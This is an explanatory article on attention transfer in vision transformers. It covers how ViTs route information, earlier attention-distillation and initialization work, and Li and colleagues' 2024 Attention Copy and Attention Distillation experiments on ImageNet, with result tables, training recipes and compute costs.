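# Attention transfer in vision transformers: training a new network from a pretrained model's attention maps

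## How a vision transformer works and what pretraining gives it

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Practitioners seldom train one from scratch for a task. They usually take a network already trained on a large set of images (a pretrained network) and train it further on the task, because the result tends to be more accurate. Attention transfer is a method for finding out where that advantage comes from. It gives a new, untrained network only the pretrained network's attention maps, which are tables of how much each part of the image contributes to the processing of every other part. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, reported that these maps alone can be enough to match the accuracy that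 the full set of pretrained weights gives on a standard benchmark. What that result means depends on which parts of the network the maps control.

### From patches to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The network divides an image into patches. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and the same learned matrix turns each patch's numbers into a vector of fixed length D, called a token. The network then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that depends only on where the patch sits in the grid. Without position embeddings, the later layers would treat the patches as an unordered set.

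The model adds a class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and after the last layer a linear classifier computes the class scores from it alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the network therefore has to carry information from the patch tokens to the class token, since the image enters only at the patch tokens and the training signal arrives only at the class token.

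### Inside a layer

The 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers. Write X for the table that holds them, one token per row. Each layer then computes

X′ = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X_next = X′ + MLP(Norm(X′))

Both blocks add their output to the tokens, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Norm is layer normalization, which rescales each token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. It widens each token from length D to 4D and then narrows it back to D, processing each token separately with the same weights.

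The attention block uses three learned matrices to compute three new vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value: Q = XW_q, K = XW_k, V = XW_v. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for how much token i reads from token j. A softmax turns each row of scores into weights: it exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The table of these weights is the attention map, and the block multiplies it by the values:

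softmax(QK^T)V

In practice, the network first divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a query vector. Papers on attention transfer usually omit this constant from the formula. A layer does all this several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own three matrices and therefore its own map. A final matrix, the output projection, combines the heads' outputs into one vector of length D per token.

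Four sizes of vision transformer are common in the literature. Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined the original three, and Touvron and colleagues added the small one.

| Model | Layers | Token length D | MLP width | Heads per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 1,536 | 6 | 22 million |
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 12 | 86 million |
| ViT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 307 million |
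| ViT-H | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 16 | 632 million |

A ViT-L computes 384 attention maps for every image (24 layers × 16 heads), each with 197 rows and 197 columns. ViT-H usually uses slightly smaller patches, 14 pixels on a side, so it has 256 patches per image.

### Routing and features

Multiplication by the attention map is the only operation above that lets one token affect another. The patch projection, normalization, the MLP, and the query, key, value and output projections each process one patch or token at a time. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) likewise notes that the projections in an attention block are equivalent to 1×1 convolutions, which are filters from older image networks that cover a single position.

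Everything in the final class vector that depends on the image gets there through the attention maps. If every map were the identity matrix, each token would read only from itself. The class token starts out the same for every image and would then go through the same operations, so its final vector would also be the same, and the network would give every image identical scores.

Li and colleagues build their experiments on this division between routing and features. Routing is the movement of information between tokens, which the attention maps alone determine. Features are the content of the token vectors, and the operations that compute them (value and output projections, normalization, MLPs) work on each token separately. The value projection belongs in this list even though V appears in the attention formula. If A is the attention map, then A(XW_v) = (AX)W_v because matrix multiplication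 is associative, so a head could mix the tokens first and apply the value projection afterwards with the same result. W_v therefore changes what each token contributes, but not how much of it each token receives. The query and key projections also act on single tokens, but they affect the rest of the network only through the map, so they count as routing. Per layer, W_q and W_k together hold 2D² weights, the value and output projections another 2D², and the MLP 8D², so about five sixths of a layer's weights belong to the features.

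Three tokens are enough for an example. Let the first token's scores against the three be 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, and the first row of the map is therefore (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Now apply that row in two different networks. In network A the three tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first token receives

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.3).

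In network B the values are (0, 2), (5, 0) and (0, −1), and the same row yields (1.0, 1.3). The two networks' outputs have no obvious similarity despite the identical routing, because the row sets only the proportions in which the values are mixed. The same maps can therefore be used with any number of different features. Changing the row while keeping the values also changes the output. With the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the first token in network A receives (0.8, 0.9).

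In a trained network, attention maps are not fully separate from features, because the maps are computed from features. The queries and keys of layer 12 come from the tokens entering that layer, and those tokens depend on every value projection and MLP in the eleven layers below. A token on a dog's ear can put most of its attention weight on the dog's other patches only because the vectors at those positions already share something that the query and key matrices pick up. A new network that copies that row of the map gets the grouping without needing the vectors that produced it.

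Experiments show directly that attention maps carry this sort of content. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a ViT without labels and found that the class token's attention weights in the last layer trace the outlines of objects. This depends on training as well as architecture. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports how well cut-outs made by thresholding the attention weights match the true objects. Their Jaccard similarity (the area that cut-out and object share, as a percentage of the area they cover together) is 45.9 for the label-free network and 27.3 for a ViT trained with labels. Success with attention maps can therefore show that a second network does well without receiving the pretrained features, but not that those features are worthless, since the pretrained network needed them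 to compute the maps.

An attention map depends on the tokens as well as on the weight matrices W_q and W_k. The matrices stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new maps for each image. Loading W_q and W_k into another network would generally not reproduce the maps, because that network would multiply the matrices by different tokens.

### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

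The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of held-out validation images for which the model gives the correct class the highest score. Disputes over attention transfer often concern gaps of two or three percentage points in top-1 accuracy.

Training from scratch means starting from random weights and training directly on the labelled task. Vision transformers at first did poorly this way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, without strong regularization (measures against memorizing the training images), a ViT trained on ImageNet alone scored a few points below a convolutional network of similar size. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, above all that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a ViT has almost none and has to learn from data how patches relate in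 space. Results improved when Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on 303 million labelled images, and their ViT-H reached 88.55% on ImageNet. Touvron and colleagues later narrowed the gap with a better training recipe, reaching 81.8% with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone.

Pretraining comes before training on the task and may use different data, a different objective or no labels. Fine-tuning then starts from all the pretrained weights, replaces the final linear layer with a new one that has the right number of classes, and trains the whole network on the task.

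Pretraining methods differ mainly in what they train the network to do. The simplest is DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, which uses supervised training to predict ImageNet's labels. MAE (masked autoencoder), from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides 75% of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct their pixels. BEiTv2 also hides patches, but trains the network to predict discrete codes that a separate network assigns to them. MoCo-v3, from Chen and colleagues, takes two random crops of each image and trains the network to give them vectors that are similar to each other and different from those of other images. DINO, from Caron and colleagues, uses a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow moving average of the network's past weights, and trains the network to predict from one crop the copy's output for another.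 DINOv2 combines DINO's objective with masked prediction, on a collection of 142 million images, according to the model list in Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that each image's vector matches its caption's, and FLIP does the same while masking part of the image.

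He and colleagues measured what MAE adds at three sizes:

| Model | From scratch | Pretrained with MAE, then fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.3% | 83.6% | 1.3 |
| ViT-L | 82.6% | 85.9% | 3.3 |
| ViT-H | 83.1% | 86.9% | 3.8 |

The pretraining used the same ImageNet photographs as the task, with the labels removed, so extra images cannot explain the gain. Larger networks gain more from pretraining, and when trained from scratch they are barely more accurate than smaller ones. Li and colleagues repeated the ViT-L comparison with their own code and got 83.0% accuracy from scratch and 85.7% after pretraining and fine-tuning. Attention transfer is meant to recover this 2.7-point gain.

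### Knowledge distillation

A trained network can also help a new one without giving it any weights. In knowledge distillation a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. For a classifier the output is a probability for each class, and it says more than a label does: a photograph with the label "wolf" may get 0.7 for wolf, 0.2 for husky and 0.1 for coyote. Touvron and colleagues write the student's loss as

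(1 − λ) × (error on the true labels) + λτ² × KL(student, teacher).

Here λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the temperature τ softens both networks' probabilities before they are compared. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum over all entries of p × log(p/q), and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) it is about 0.30. Since each row of an attention map also consists of positive weights that add up to 1, the same measure can compare the attention maps of two networks.

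Distillation can pass on properties of the teacher that its accuracy doesn't measure. Touvron and colleagues used a variant of this method to train two ViT-B students, one from each of two teachers with almost equal accuracy. The student taught by a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy reached 81.9%, while the student taught by a convolutional network with 81.7% accuracy reached 82.7%. The researchers think the convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images probably reached the student through the teacher's outputs.

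### The usual account of what pretraining gives

The standard explanation for the gain from pretraining is that it teaches the network useful features. Li and colleagues describe this view as widely accepted. He and colleagues likewise reason that hiding most of an image creates a hard task, which encourages the network to learn useful features.

Good evidence supports this account. In linear probing, a pretrained network is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on its final vectors. A ViT-L pretrained with MoCo-v3 reaches 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet this way. Caron and colleagues tested a small ViT pretrained with DINO without training a classifier. They gave each image the class of the training images with the nearest vectors, and 78.3% of the answers were correct. Both networks were pretrained without labels, so their features must already separate the classes fairly well.

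But how well the frozen features do is a poor guide to how much the weights are worth as a starting point. In the main ablations of He and colleagues, a ViT-L pretrained with MAE gets 73.5% under linear probing, well below MoCo-v3. After fine-tuning the order flips, with 85.9% for their best MAE model and 84.1% for MoCo-v3. He and colleagues keep the feature account and amend it. MAE's features, they argue, are strong but not linearly separable, and in support they show that unfreezing only the last layer lifts the 73.5% to 81.0%. That is a reasonable reading, though unfreezing a layer frees its query and key matrices along with its MLP, so the new accuracy could owe something to better routing. (Unfreezing the last MLP alone already gives 79.1%, which suggests that most of it does not.)

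Full fine-tuning has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. The new network starts with the pretrained W_q and W_k, which shape the attention maps, and the pretrained value projections and MLPs, which compute the features. Training then updates all of them together. The 2.7-point gain could come from the maps, the features, or the combination of the two, and comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch can't show which.

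## Earlier work on transferring attention, 2017 to 2023

To separate the effect of attention maps from that of features, researchers have to give a network the maps without the features. Before 2024, several groups had transferred attention from one network to another, usually as a target for a smaller network to match or as a way to set the initial weights. But in most of these experiments, the new network also received features, or "attention" meant something other than a table of how much each token draws on the others.

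### Attention as a target for a smaller network

The name "attention transfer" is older than the vision transformer. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, used it for a way of training convolutional networks. A layer of such a network outputs C numbers for every position in a grid. Zagoruyko and Komodakis squared the numbers at each position and added them up:

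F(A) = |A_1|² + |A_2|² + … + |A_C|²

This gives one number per position, which is large where the layer responds strongly. They flattened the grid into a vector Q, scaled it to length 1, and trained a small student network with the loss

(error on the true labels) + (β/2) × Σ_j ‖Q_S^j − Q_T^j‖.

S and T stand for student and teacher, j runs over the chosen layers, and β sets the weight of the matching term.

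On ImageNet, the method lowered the top-1 error of an 18-layer network from 30.4% to 29.3%. Its 34-layer teacher had an error of 26.1%, so the student closed about a quarter of the gap. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried matching all C numbers at each position. This lowered the error from 8.77% to 8.51%, while matching the summed maps lowered it to 7.93%. They suggest that the maps carry information that is more important for transfer than the full activations. The student's layers were also narrower than the teacher's, so it may have been too small to reproduce the full activations.

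These maps have one number per position, which summarizes the features there, whereas a transformer's attention maps have one number per pair of tokens. The result therefore concerns a compressed form of the features and provides little evidence about how information is routed between tokens.

A transformer computes its attention maps anyway, so a student can match them directly. *MiniLM* (2020), by Wenhui Wang and colleagues, used self-attention distillation to compress pretrained language models. Wang, Yang and van de Weijer (2022), in *Attention Distillation*, applied the idea to vision transformers pretrained without labels. Their loss has two terms:

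‖E_T − P(E_S)‖ + λ × KL(A_T, A_S)

E is the final vector of the class token, and P is a learned projection that maps the student's vector to the teacher's dimension. A is the class token's row of the attention map in the last layer, so the student matches one row per head and none of the patch tokens' rows. If the student has fewer heads than the teacher, the method merges the rows of all heads into one before comparing them. If the student uses larger patches, the method interpolates the teacher's row to the coarser grid.

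The researchers tested this on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 images. The teacher, a ViT-S pretrained with MAE, had a linear probing accuracy of 79.4%. The students were versions of ViT-T, a smaller model with tokens of length 192.

| Student | Feature term only | Feature and attention terms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 6 heads, 16-pixel patches | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| 8 layers, 3 heads, 32-pixel patches | 68.6% | 73.8% |

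The attention term helped more when the student's architecture differed more from the teacher's, and for the 8-layer student it closed almost half of the remaining gap. But the 12-layer student gained much more from matching the class token's vector, which added 14.1 points to the 63.7% it reached with MAE pretraining and no teacher. Matching attention as well added another 1.5 points. Matching the attention of all 12 layers gave 78.7%, slightly worse than matching the last layer alone.

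Wang and colleagues also found that students of other distillation methods, which match only features, ended up with attention unlike the teacher's, so similar features evidently don't guarantee similar attention. They did not test the attention term without the feature term, so what it could do alone remained unknown. As Li and colleagues point out about this kind of work, the student was learning the same function as the teacher in a smaller network, whereas the question about pretraining concerns a network that goes on to learn a different task.

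### Attention as a starting point

A network may also benefit from pretraining because its weights end up in a good place to start learning from, whatever the pretraining taught it. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, examined this possibility with a synthetic puzzle, which *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) still uses as a testbed. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. An input looks like this:

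a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

The network has to output the value of every variable. Here a is 1, so b is −1. The rest of the chain gives −1 for e and f, and 1 for d and c. In the main experiments, each chain had 12 variables in scrambled order, and training gave the correct answers for only the first six in the chain. Accuracy on the other six measures whether the network can continue the reasoning past the length it trained on.

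BERT, a language transformer pretrained on ordinary text, did much better on the later variables than the same architecture with random initial weights, and it learned in far fewer passes through the data. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that it did not come from what BERT had learned about those symbols in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at how information has to move in the puzzle. A value must get from one occurrence of a variable to another, possibly far away, and from the right side of a clause to the left. Pretrained BERT already had heads with both patterns before any training on the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind association heads, where each token attends to other occurrences of the same token, and the second kind manipulation heads, where each token attends to nearby positions.

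To test whether these heads explained the advantage, the researchers wrote the two patterns by hand. The association target spreads a token's weight evenly over the other occurrences of that token. The manipulation target weights a token and its two neighbours on each side in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 2 : 1. The researchers took a randomly initialized BERT, chose two heads in every layer, and trained the network on random token sequences to minimize the KL divergence between those heads' maps and the targets. They then trained the network on LEGO.

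This network continued chains much better than one with ordinary random weights, although it had never processed real text. The researchers conclude that "much of the advantage" of pretraining comes from having learned these patterns. On a harder puzzle built from permutations of three elements, the imitation matched and even outperformed pretraining, though no network generalized far beyond the training length.

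This is probably the best evidence from before 2024 that attention patterns can cause some of the benefit of pretraining. Even for LEGO, the evidence has limits. The paper reports the comparison as accuracy curves, without a figure for the share of the benefit recovered, and absolute accuracy varied considerably between runs. The experiment set the patterns only at the start, and training on LEGO could change them afterwards, although Li and colleagues describe them as hardcoded. Training the heads to match the target maps could also have changed the MLPs and value projections in lower layers, since later maps depend on them, but those weights could not have learned about language from random tokens.

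Zhang and colleagues did use truly fixed patterns in another experiment, on real language. They replaced BERT's attention heads with convolutions and three hand-written maps: the association pattern, and two in which every token reads from one of the special tokens that mark the start of the text and its divisions. After standard pretraining, this model had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 82.5 on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, against 88.2 for BERT. A version with three ordinary heads added scored 88.1. So language needs routing that these hand-written patterns don't supply, although two patterns are enough for LEGO.

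Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, took the idea of a good starting point to vision transformers and left out the preliminary training altogether. They noticed two regularities in the weights of pretrained networks. The product of the query and key matrices tends to have positive numbers on its diagonal, and the product of the value and output projections tends to have negative ones. They set the initial weights to imitate this:

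W_q W_k^T ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I

W_v W_o ≈ α₂Z₂ − β₂I

Z₁ and Z₂ are random noise, I is the identity matrix, and the constants α and β set how much of each goes in. If W_q W_k^T were exactly the identity, the attention score between two tokens would be the dot product of their vectors, so tokens would attend most to tokens similar to themselves. The method uses sinusoidal position embeddings, which are similar for neighbouring patches, so at the start of training each token attends mostly to itself and its surroundings.

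How much this helps on ImageNet depends on the training recipe:

| Model and recipe | Default initialization | Imitation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, 150 epochs, simpler recipe | 67.80% | 71.92% | 4.1 |
| ViT-T, 300 epochs, DeiT-style recipe | 72.08% | 72.65% | 0.6 |
| ViT-S, 300 epochs, DeiT-style recipe | 79.83% | 80.36% | 0.5 |

Most of the gain disappears under the longer and stronger training recipe. Imitation seems to teach the network early on what it would otherwise mostly learn for itself.

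Trockman and Kolter also compared their formula with pretrained weights. They copied the query, key, value and output projection weights of an ImageNet-pretrained network into a new one, along with its position embeddings, left the rest random, and trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91.15%, against 91.38% for the formula and 87.39% for a network with only the sinusoidal position embeddings. Because copied attention weights don't reproduce the pretrained maps in an otherwise random network, this result doesn't show that pretrained attention is worth no more than a preference for similar and nearby patches.

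Mimetic initialization also set the value and output projections, so it mixed routing with features. The ablations don't settle which pair of matrices mattered more. In the paper's table, imitating only the query and key weights gives 89.17% accuracy and imitating only the value and output projections gives 87.23%, but according to the accompanying text, leaving out the value side caused the greater loss. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) applied the same approach to the MLPs.

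### What observation could not establish

Other researchers, including Walmer and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, all in 2023, studied the attention of pretrained vision transformers without transferring it. Li and colleagues describe the differences reported in these studies as qualitative observations. Such observations can't show whether the attention patterns cause the gain from pretraining. A pretrained network also has different features from one trained from scratch, and it computes its attention maps from those features, so better features could produce both the different maps and the higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty after observing association heads in BERT, so they built such heads into an untrained network.

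An experiment on cause has to move the routing and leave the features behind. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *GLoMo*, had already come close to this with a design that computes the two in separate networks. A graph network takes a sequence of words (or pixels) and produces a table G of weights between every pair of them:

G_ij = ReLU(k_i · q_j + b)² / Σ_m ReLU(k_m · q_j + b)²

Here k and q are keys and queries, b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of G sums to 1, like each row of an attention map, but many weights can be exactly zero. A feature network uses G to mix the words' vectors. The researchers trained both networks together on Wikipedia to predict the surrounding words, then discarded the feature network and froze the graph network. On a new task, the graph network computed graphs for each input, and the task's model used them to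 form weighted sums of its own features.

On SQuAD this raised F1 from 78.73 to 79.90, while random graphs gave only 78.82, so the content of the learned graphs mattered. But all the language models in these experiments also used pretrained word vectors, so they transferred features as well as graphs. The image experiments transferred only the graphs. Yang and colleagues trained a graph network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and fed its graphs into an 18-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary supervised learning. Accuracy rose from 90.93% to 91.55%, averaged over five runs. With a 34-layer network it rose from 91.42% to 91.70%.

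In that experiment, a network received pretrained relation graphs but no pretrained features, and used the graphs on a different task. The gains were small, and the paper doesn't compare them with the gains from pretrained features or all the pretrained weights in the same network, so the share of pretraining's benefit that came from the graphs is unknown. The convolutional network could also move information between positions through its own filters, so the graphs determined only part of that movement.

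A vision transformer allows a cleaner test without a special architecture, because its attention maps already determine how information moves between tokens. A randomly initialized student would receive only a pretrained network's maps and train on a task other than the one used for pretraining. Its accuracy would then be compared with that of training from scratch and of fine-tuning all the pretrained weights. If the student did no better than training from scratch, the maps alone would not be enough to produce the benefit of pretraining. Accuracy close to fine-tuning would mean that a network could get most of that benefit without inheriting the pretrained features. None of the experiments up to 2023 described here made this comparison.

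## The 2024 experiment: copying and distilling attention maps

Li and colleagues made this comparison with two ViT-Ls. The teacher was pretrained with MAE on ImageNet photographs without labels. The student started from random weights and learned to classify the same photographs. Because the teacher had never trained on classification, any benefit of its attention maps must come from what it learned from reconstructing images.

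The researchers transferred the maps in two ways. In Attention Copy, the student uses the teacher's maps in place of its own. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own maps, and the loss penalizes differences from the teacher's.

### Attention Copy

For each training image, Attention Copy works as follows:

1. The teacher processes the image and computes its maps, 16 in each of 24 layers.
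2. The student turns the same image into tokens with its own patch projection, class token and position embeddings.
3. In each layer, every head of the student computes values from the student's tokens and mixes them with the map from the corresponding head of the teacher.
4. The student's output projection, normalization and MLP complete the layer.
5. After the last layer, the student's classifier computes class scores, and the error on the true label is the loss.

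With subscripts t for teacher and s for student, each head computes

softmax(Q_t K_t^T) V_s.

Gradients update only the student's patch projection, position embeddings, value and output projections, normalization, MLPs and classifier. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and the student's query and key matrices have no effect on the output. The student can therefore improve its features but cannot change the attention maps.

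Li and colleagues released a PyTorch version of their code, *attention transfer*, which lets readers check that only the attention maps pass between the networks. The code loads the pretrained weights into the teacher alone. All of the student's weights, including the position embeddings, start out random.

The teacher also has to produce useful attention maps for images unlike those it was pretrained on. As He and colleagues describe, MAE's main network processes only the visible quarter of each image's patches during pretraining, and the images are plain crops, some of them mirrored. During transfer, the teacher processes all 196 patches, and the training images usually combine two photographs. Two common regularization methods create these images. Mixup averages the pixels of both photographs, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one onto the other. In the released code, the teacher and student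 receive the same combined image.

Because the attention maps depend on the image, both the teacher and the student have to run to classify a new photograph, which roughly doubles the computation. Li and colleagues therefore present copying mainly as a tool for scientific study.

### Attention Distillation

In Attention Distillation, the student is an ordinary vision transformer with its own queries, keys and maps. The teacher processes each training image alongside it, and the loss has two terms:

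L = L_task + λ L_dist

L_dist = Σ H(A_t, A_s)

L_task is the classification error. A_t and A_s are a teacher map and the corresponding student map, and the sum runs over all the heads and layers chosen for distillation. H is the cross-entropy. For one row of a map, with teacher weights p and student weights q, it is

H(p, q) = −Σ_j p_j log q_j.

Take a teacher row of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a student row of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

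0.7 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.986.

If the student's row matched the teacher's exactly, the cross-entropy would still be 0.802, which is the entropy of the teacher's row, a measure of how spread out its weights are. The student's actual cross-entropy is 0.184 higher, and this difference is the KL divergence between the rows. Since the teacher is frozen, training can't change the entropy of its row, so minimizing the cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

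The gradient of H with respect to the student's three scores (the softmax inputs) is q − p, here (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the first score and lowers the other two. The classification loss also has a gradient with respect to these scores, and where the two gradients point in different directions, the student's map ends up as a compromise that depends on λ.

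The exact scale of L_dist therefore matters, and the paper and the released code differ on it. The paper describes a sum over heads and layers, while the code sums over layers but averages over heads, rows and images. With a 16-head ViT-L and the same λ, following the paper's description literally would make the penalty 16 times as strong as in the code.

Even with the averaging, the penalty is large at first. An untrained student spreads its attention almost evenly, and the cross-entropy between any teacher row and a uniform row of 197 weights is log 197, or about 5.3. Summing over 18 layers gives about 95, and multiplying by λ = 3 gives about 285. The classification loss for 1,000 classes starts at around log 1000, or 6.9. Part of the 285 is the teacher's entropy, which has no gradient, but the rest still pushes the student strongly to match the teacher's maps early in training.

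The matching term also affects the student's features, because the student computes its maps from its own tokens and the gradient flows back through the value projections and MLPs of the layers below. The student never receives the teacher's features, but it has to learn features from which it can compute the teacher's maps. With copying, it doesn't have to learn such features, because it uses the teacher's maps directly. A good result with copying is therefore stronger evidence about routing alone than an equally good result with distillation.

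After training, the student runs without the teacher. It is a standard ViT-L, with the same size and inference compute as a fine-tuned ViT-L.

Ordinary knowledge distillation would not have worked directly in this setting, because an MAE model has no class probabilities for the student to match. A transformer computes attention maps whatever its pretraining task. However, both networks must compute attention maps, and matching the maps one to one requires the same number of tokens and heads. The length D of each token vector can differ, since it doesn't affect the size of a map.

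### The main result and the random teacher

Li and colleagues report these accuracies for ViT-L on ImageNet-1K:

| Method | Teacher | Top-1 accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | none | 83.0% | 0% |
| Attention Copy | MAE | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Attention Copy | MAE, then fine-tuned | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| Attention Distillation | MAE | 85.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | none | 85.7% | 100% |
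| Attention Copy | random weights | 72.7% | negative |
| Attention Distillation | random weights | 76.3% | negative |

The share of the gap closed compares a method's gain over training from scratch with the gain from fine-tuning. For copying from the MAE teacher it is

(85.1 − 83.0) / (85.7 − 83.0) = 2.1 / 2.7 = 77.8%.

A student with no pretrained weights gets more than three quarters of the benefit of pretraining from the teacher's attention maps, which it can't adjust. Li and colleagues find this surprising because the teacher learned those maps while training to reconstruct pixels.

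To test how much the difference in task lowers accuracy, the researchers also copied maps from the fine-tuned MAE model. Accuracy rose to 85.6%, close to the teacher's own 85.7%. They conclude that adapting the maps to the task helps but isn't crucial, and they note that the pretraining images came from the same dataset. This experiment can't measure the value of pretraining alone, because the fine-tuned teacher had also trained on ImageNet's labels and its maps may reflect what it learned from them. It does show that a network that learns its own features can nearly match the teacher's accuracy if the maps suit the task.

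The content of the pretrained maps must be what helps the student, because maps from a randomly initialized teacher made it worse. Compared with training from scratch, the student scored 10.3 points lower when it copied those maps and 6.7 points lower when they were distilled into it. Copying limits what the student can learn, and distillation constrains it by adding a matching term to the loss. If the benefit came from either constraint reducing overfitting, whatever the maps contain, the untrained teacher should have helped too.

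The 72.7% is still high for a network with almost no useful routing. In an untrained teacher, every token reads about equally from all the others, so copying its maps gives each token little more than an average over the whole image. The classifier's design probably explains part of the accuracy. By default, the released code classifies the average of the final patch tokens rather than the class token, so evidence from separate patches can reach the classifier without attention, and many photographs are recognizable from local texture and colour. Replacing these nearly uniform maps with MAE's adds 12.4 points.

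A stronger control than a random teacher would use the attention maps of a ViT-L trained from scratch with labels. If a student of that teacher also scored well above 83.0%, part of the benefit would come from having any trained teacher rather than from pretraining. Li and colleagues don't report this experiment for ViT-L.

### Distillation weight and number of layers

The 85.7% for distillation depends on two choices. One is the weight λ, and the other is how many of the 24 layers to distill, counting from the bottom of the network. The student is free to form its own maps in the rest. Li and colleagues varied each in turn:

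| Layers distilled | λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.3 | 84.7% |
| 18 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 18 | 3 | 85.7% |
| 21 | 1 | 85.5% |
| 24 | 1 | 85.1% |

The main result uses 18 layers and λ = 3. The researchers say they used λ = 1 in their other distillation experiments for simplicity. In this setting, λ = 1 closes 85% of the gap and λ = 0.3 closes 63%. The conclusion that maps supply most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the tuning, but distillation does need it to match fine-tuning exactly.

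The best λ was the largest the researchers tried, so a larger one might do better. They suggest that a strong penalty makes the student learn useful maps sooner, so the maps can guide feature learning from an earlier stage. They think matching all 24 layers may hurt because MAE's last maps suit reconstruction better than classification. Matching 21 layers worked best at λ = 1, but they don't report a run with 21 layers at λ = 3.

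Each of these figures appears to come from a single run. The paper has no error bars because the researchers considered repeated runs too expensive, but they put the typical standard deviation below 0.2 points. If it were 0.2, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the gains over training from scratch are far too large to be chance. The 0.6-point gap between copying and distillation is probably real, but less certain. The ranking of 18, 21 and 24 layers could easily change in a second set of runs, and the tie between distillation and fine-tuning means only that they are within a few tenths of a point of each other.

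### Training recipes and the length of the baselines

Copying and distillation also used different training recipes:

| Setting | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Layers transferred | 24 | first 18 |
| Epochs | 100 | 200 |
| Warmup epochs | 5 | 20 |
| Base learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Layerwise learning rate decay | 0.75 | none |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Drop path | 0 | 0.2 |

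An epoch is one pass through the training images. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and drop path randomly skips blocks of the network during training. Both are meant to reduce overfitting, and both are stronger in the distillation recipe. Each recipe uses 2,048 images per training step and keeps a slow moving average of the weights.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check the number of layers. The released command for distillation specifies 18, but the main script never passes this setting to the model. The model therefore uses its default of 21, which also applies to copying.

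Li and colleagues don't give a training recipe or number of epochs for the two baselines, training from scratch and fine-tuning, and their released code has no commands for them. However, they describe their results as a faithful reimplementation of the official MAE code. In the MAE paper, Kaiming He and colleagues trained ViT-L from scratch for 200 epochs and fine-tuned it for 50, which is also the default in the script that Li and colleagues adapted from the MAE code. The baselines therefore most likely ran for 200 and 50 epochs.

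If it is correct, extra training can't explain the gain over training from scratch, because distillation ran for the same 200 epochs as that baseline and copying ran for only 100. Fine-tuning reached the same 85.7% as distillation in 50 epochs. A network that starts from the pretrained weights then learns the task much faster, an advantage that the accuracy table doesn't show. It is unknown whether 200 epochs of fine-tuning would have raised its accuracy further.

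### What attention transfer costs

Each training step also costs more, because the teacher has to process every image. With a ViT-L, 16 images per step and one 16 GB graphics card, Li and colleagues measured:

| Method | Memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.4 GB | 0.93 s |
| Attention Copy or Distillation | 11.1 GB | 1.23 s |

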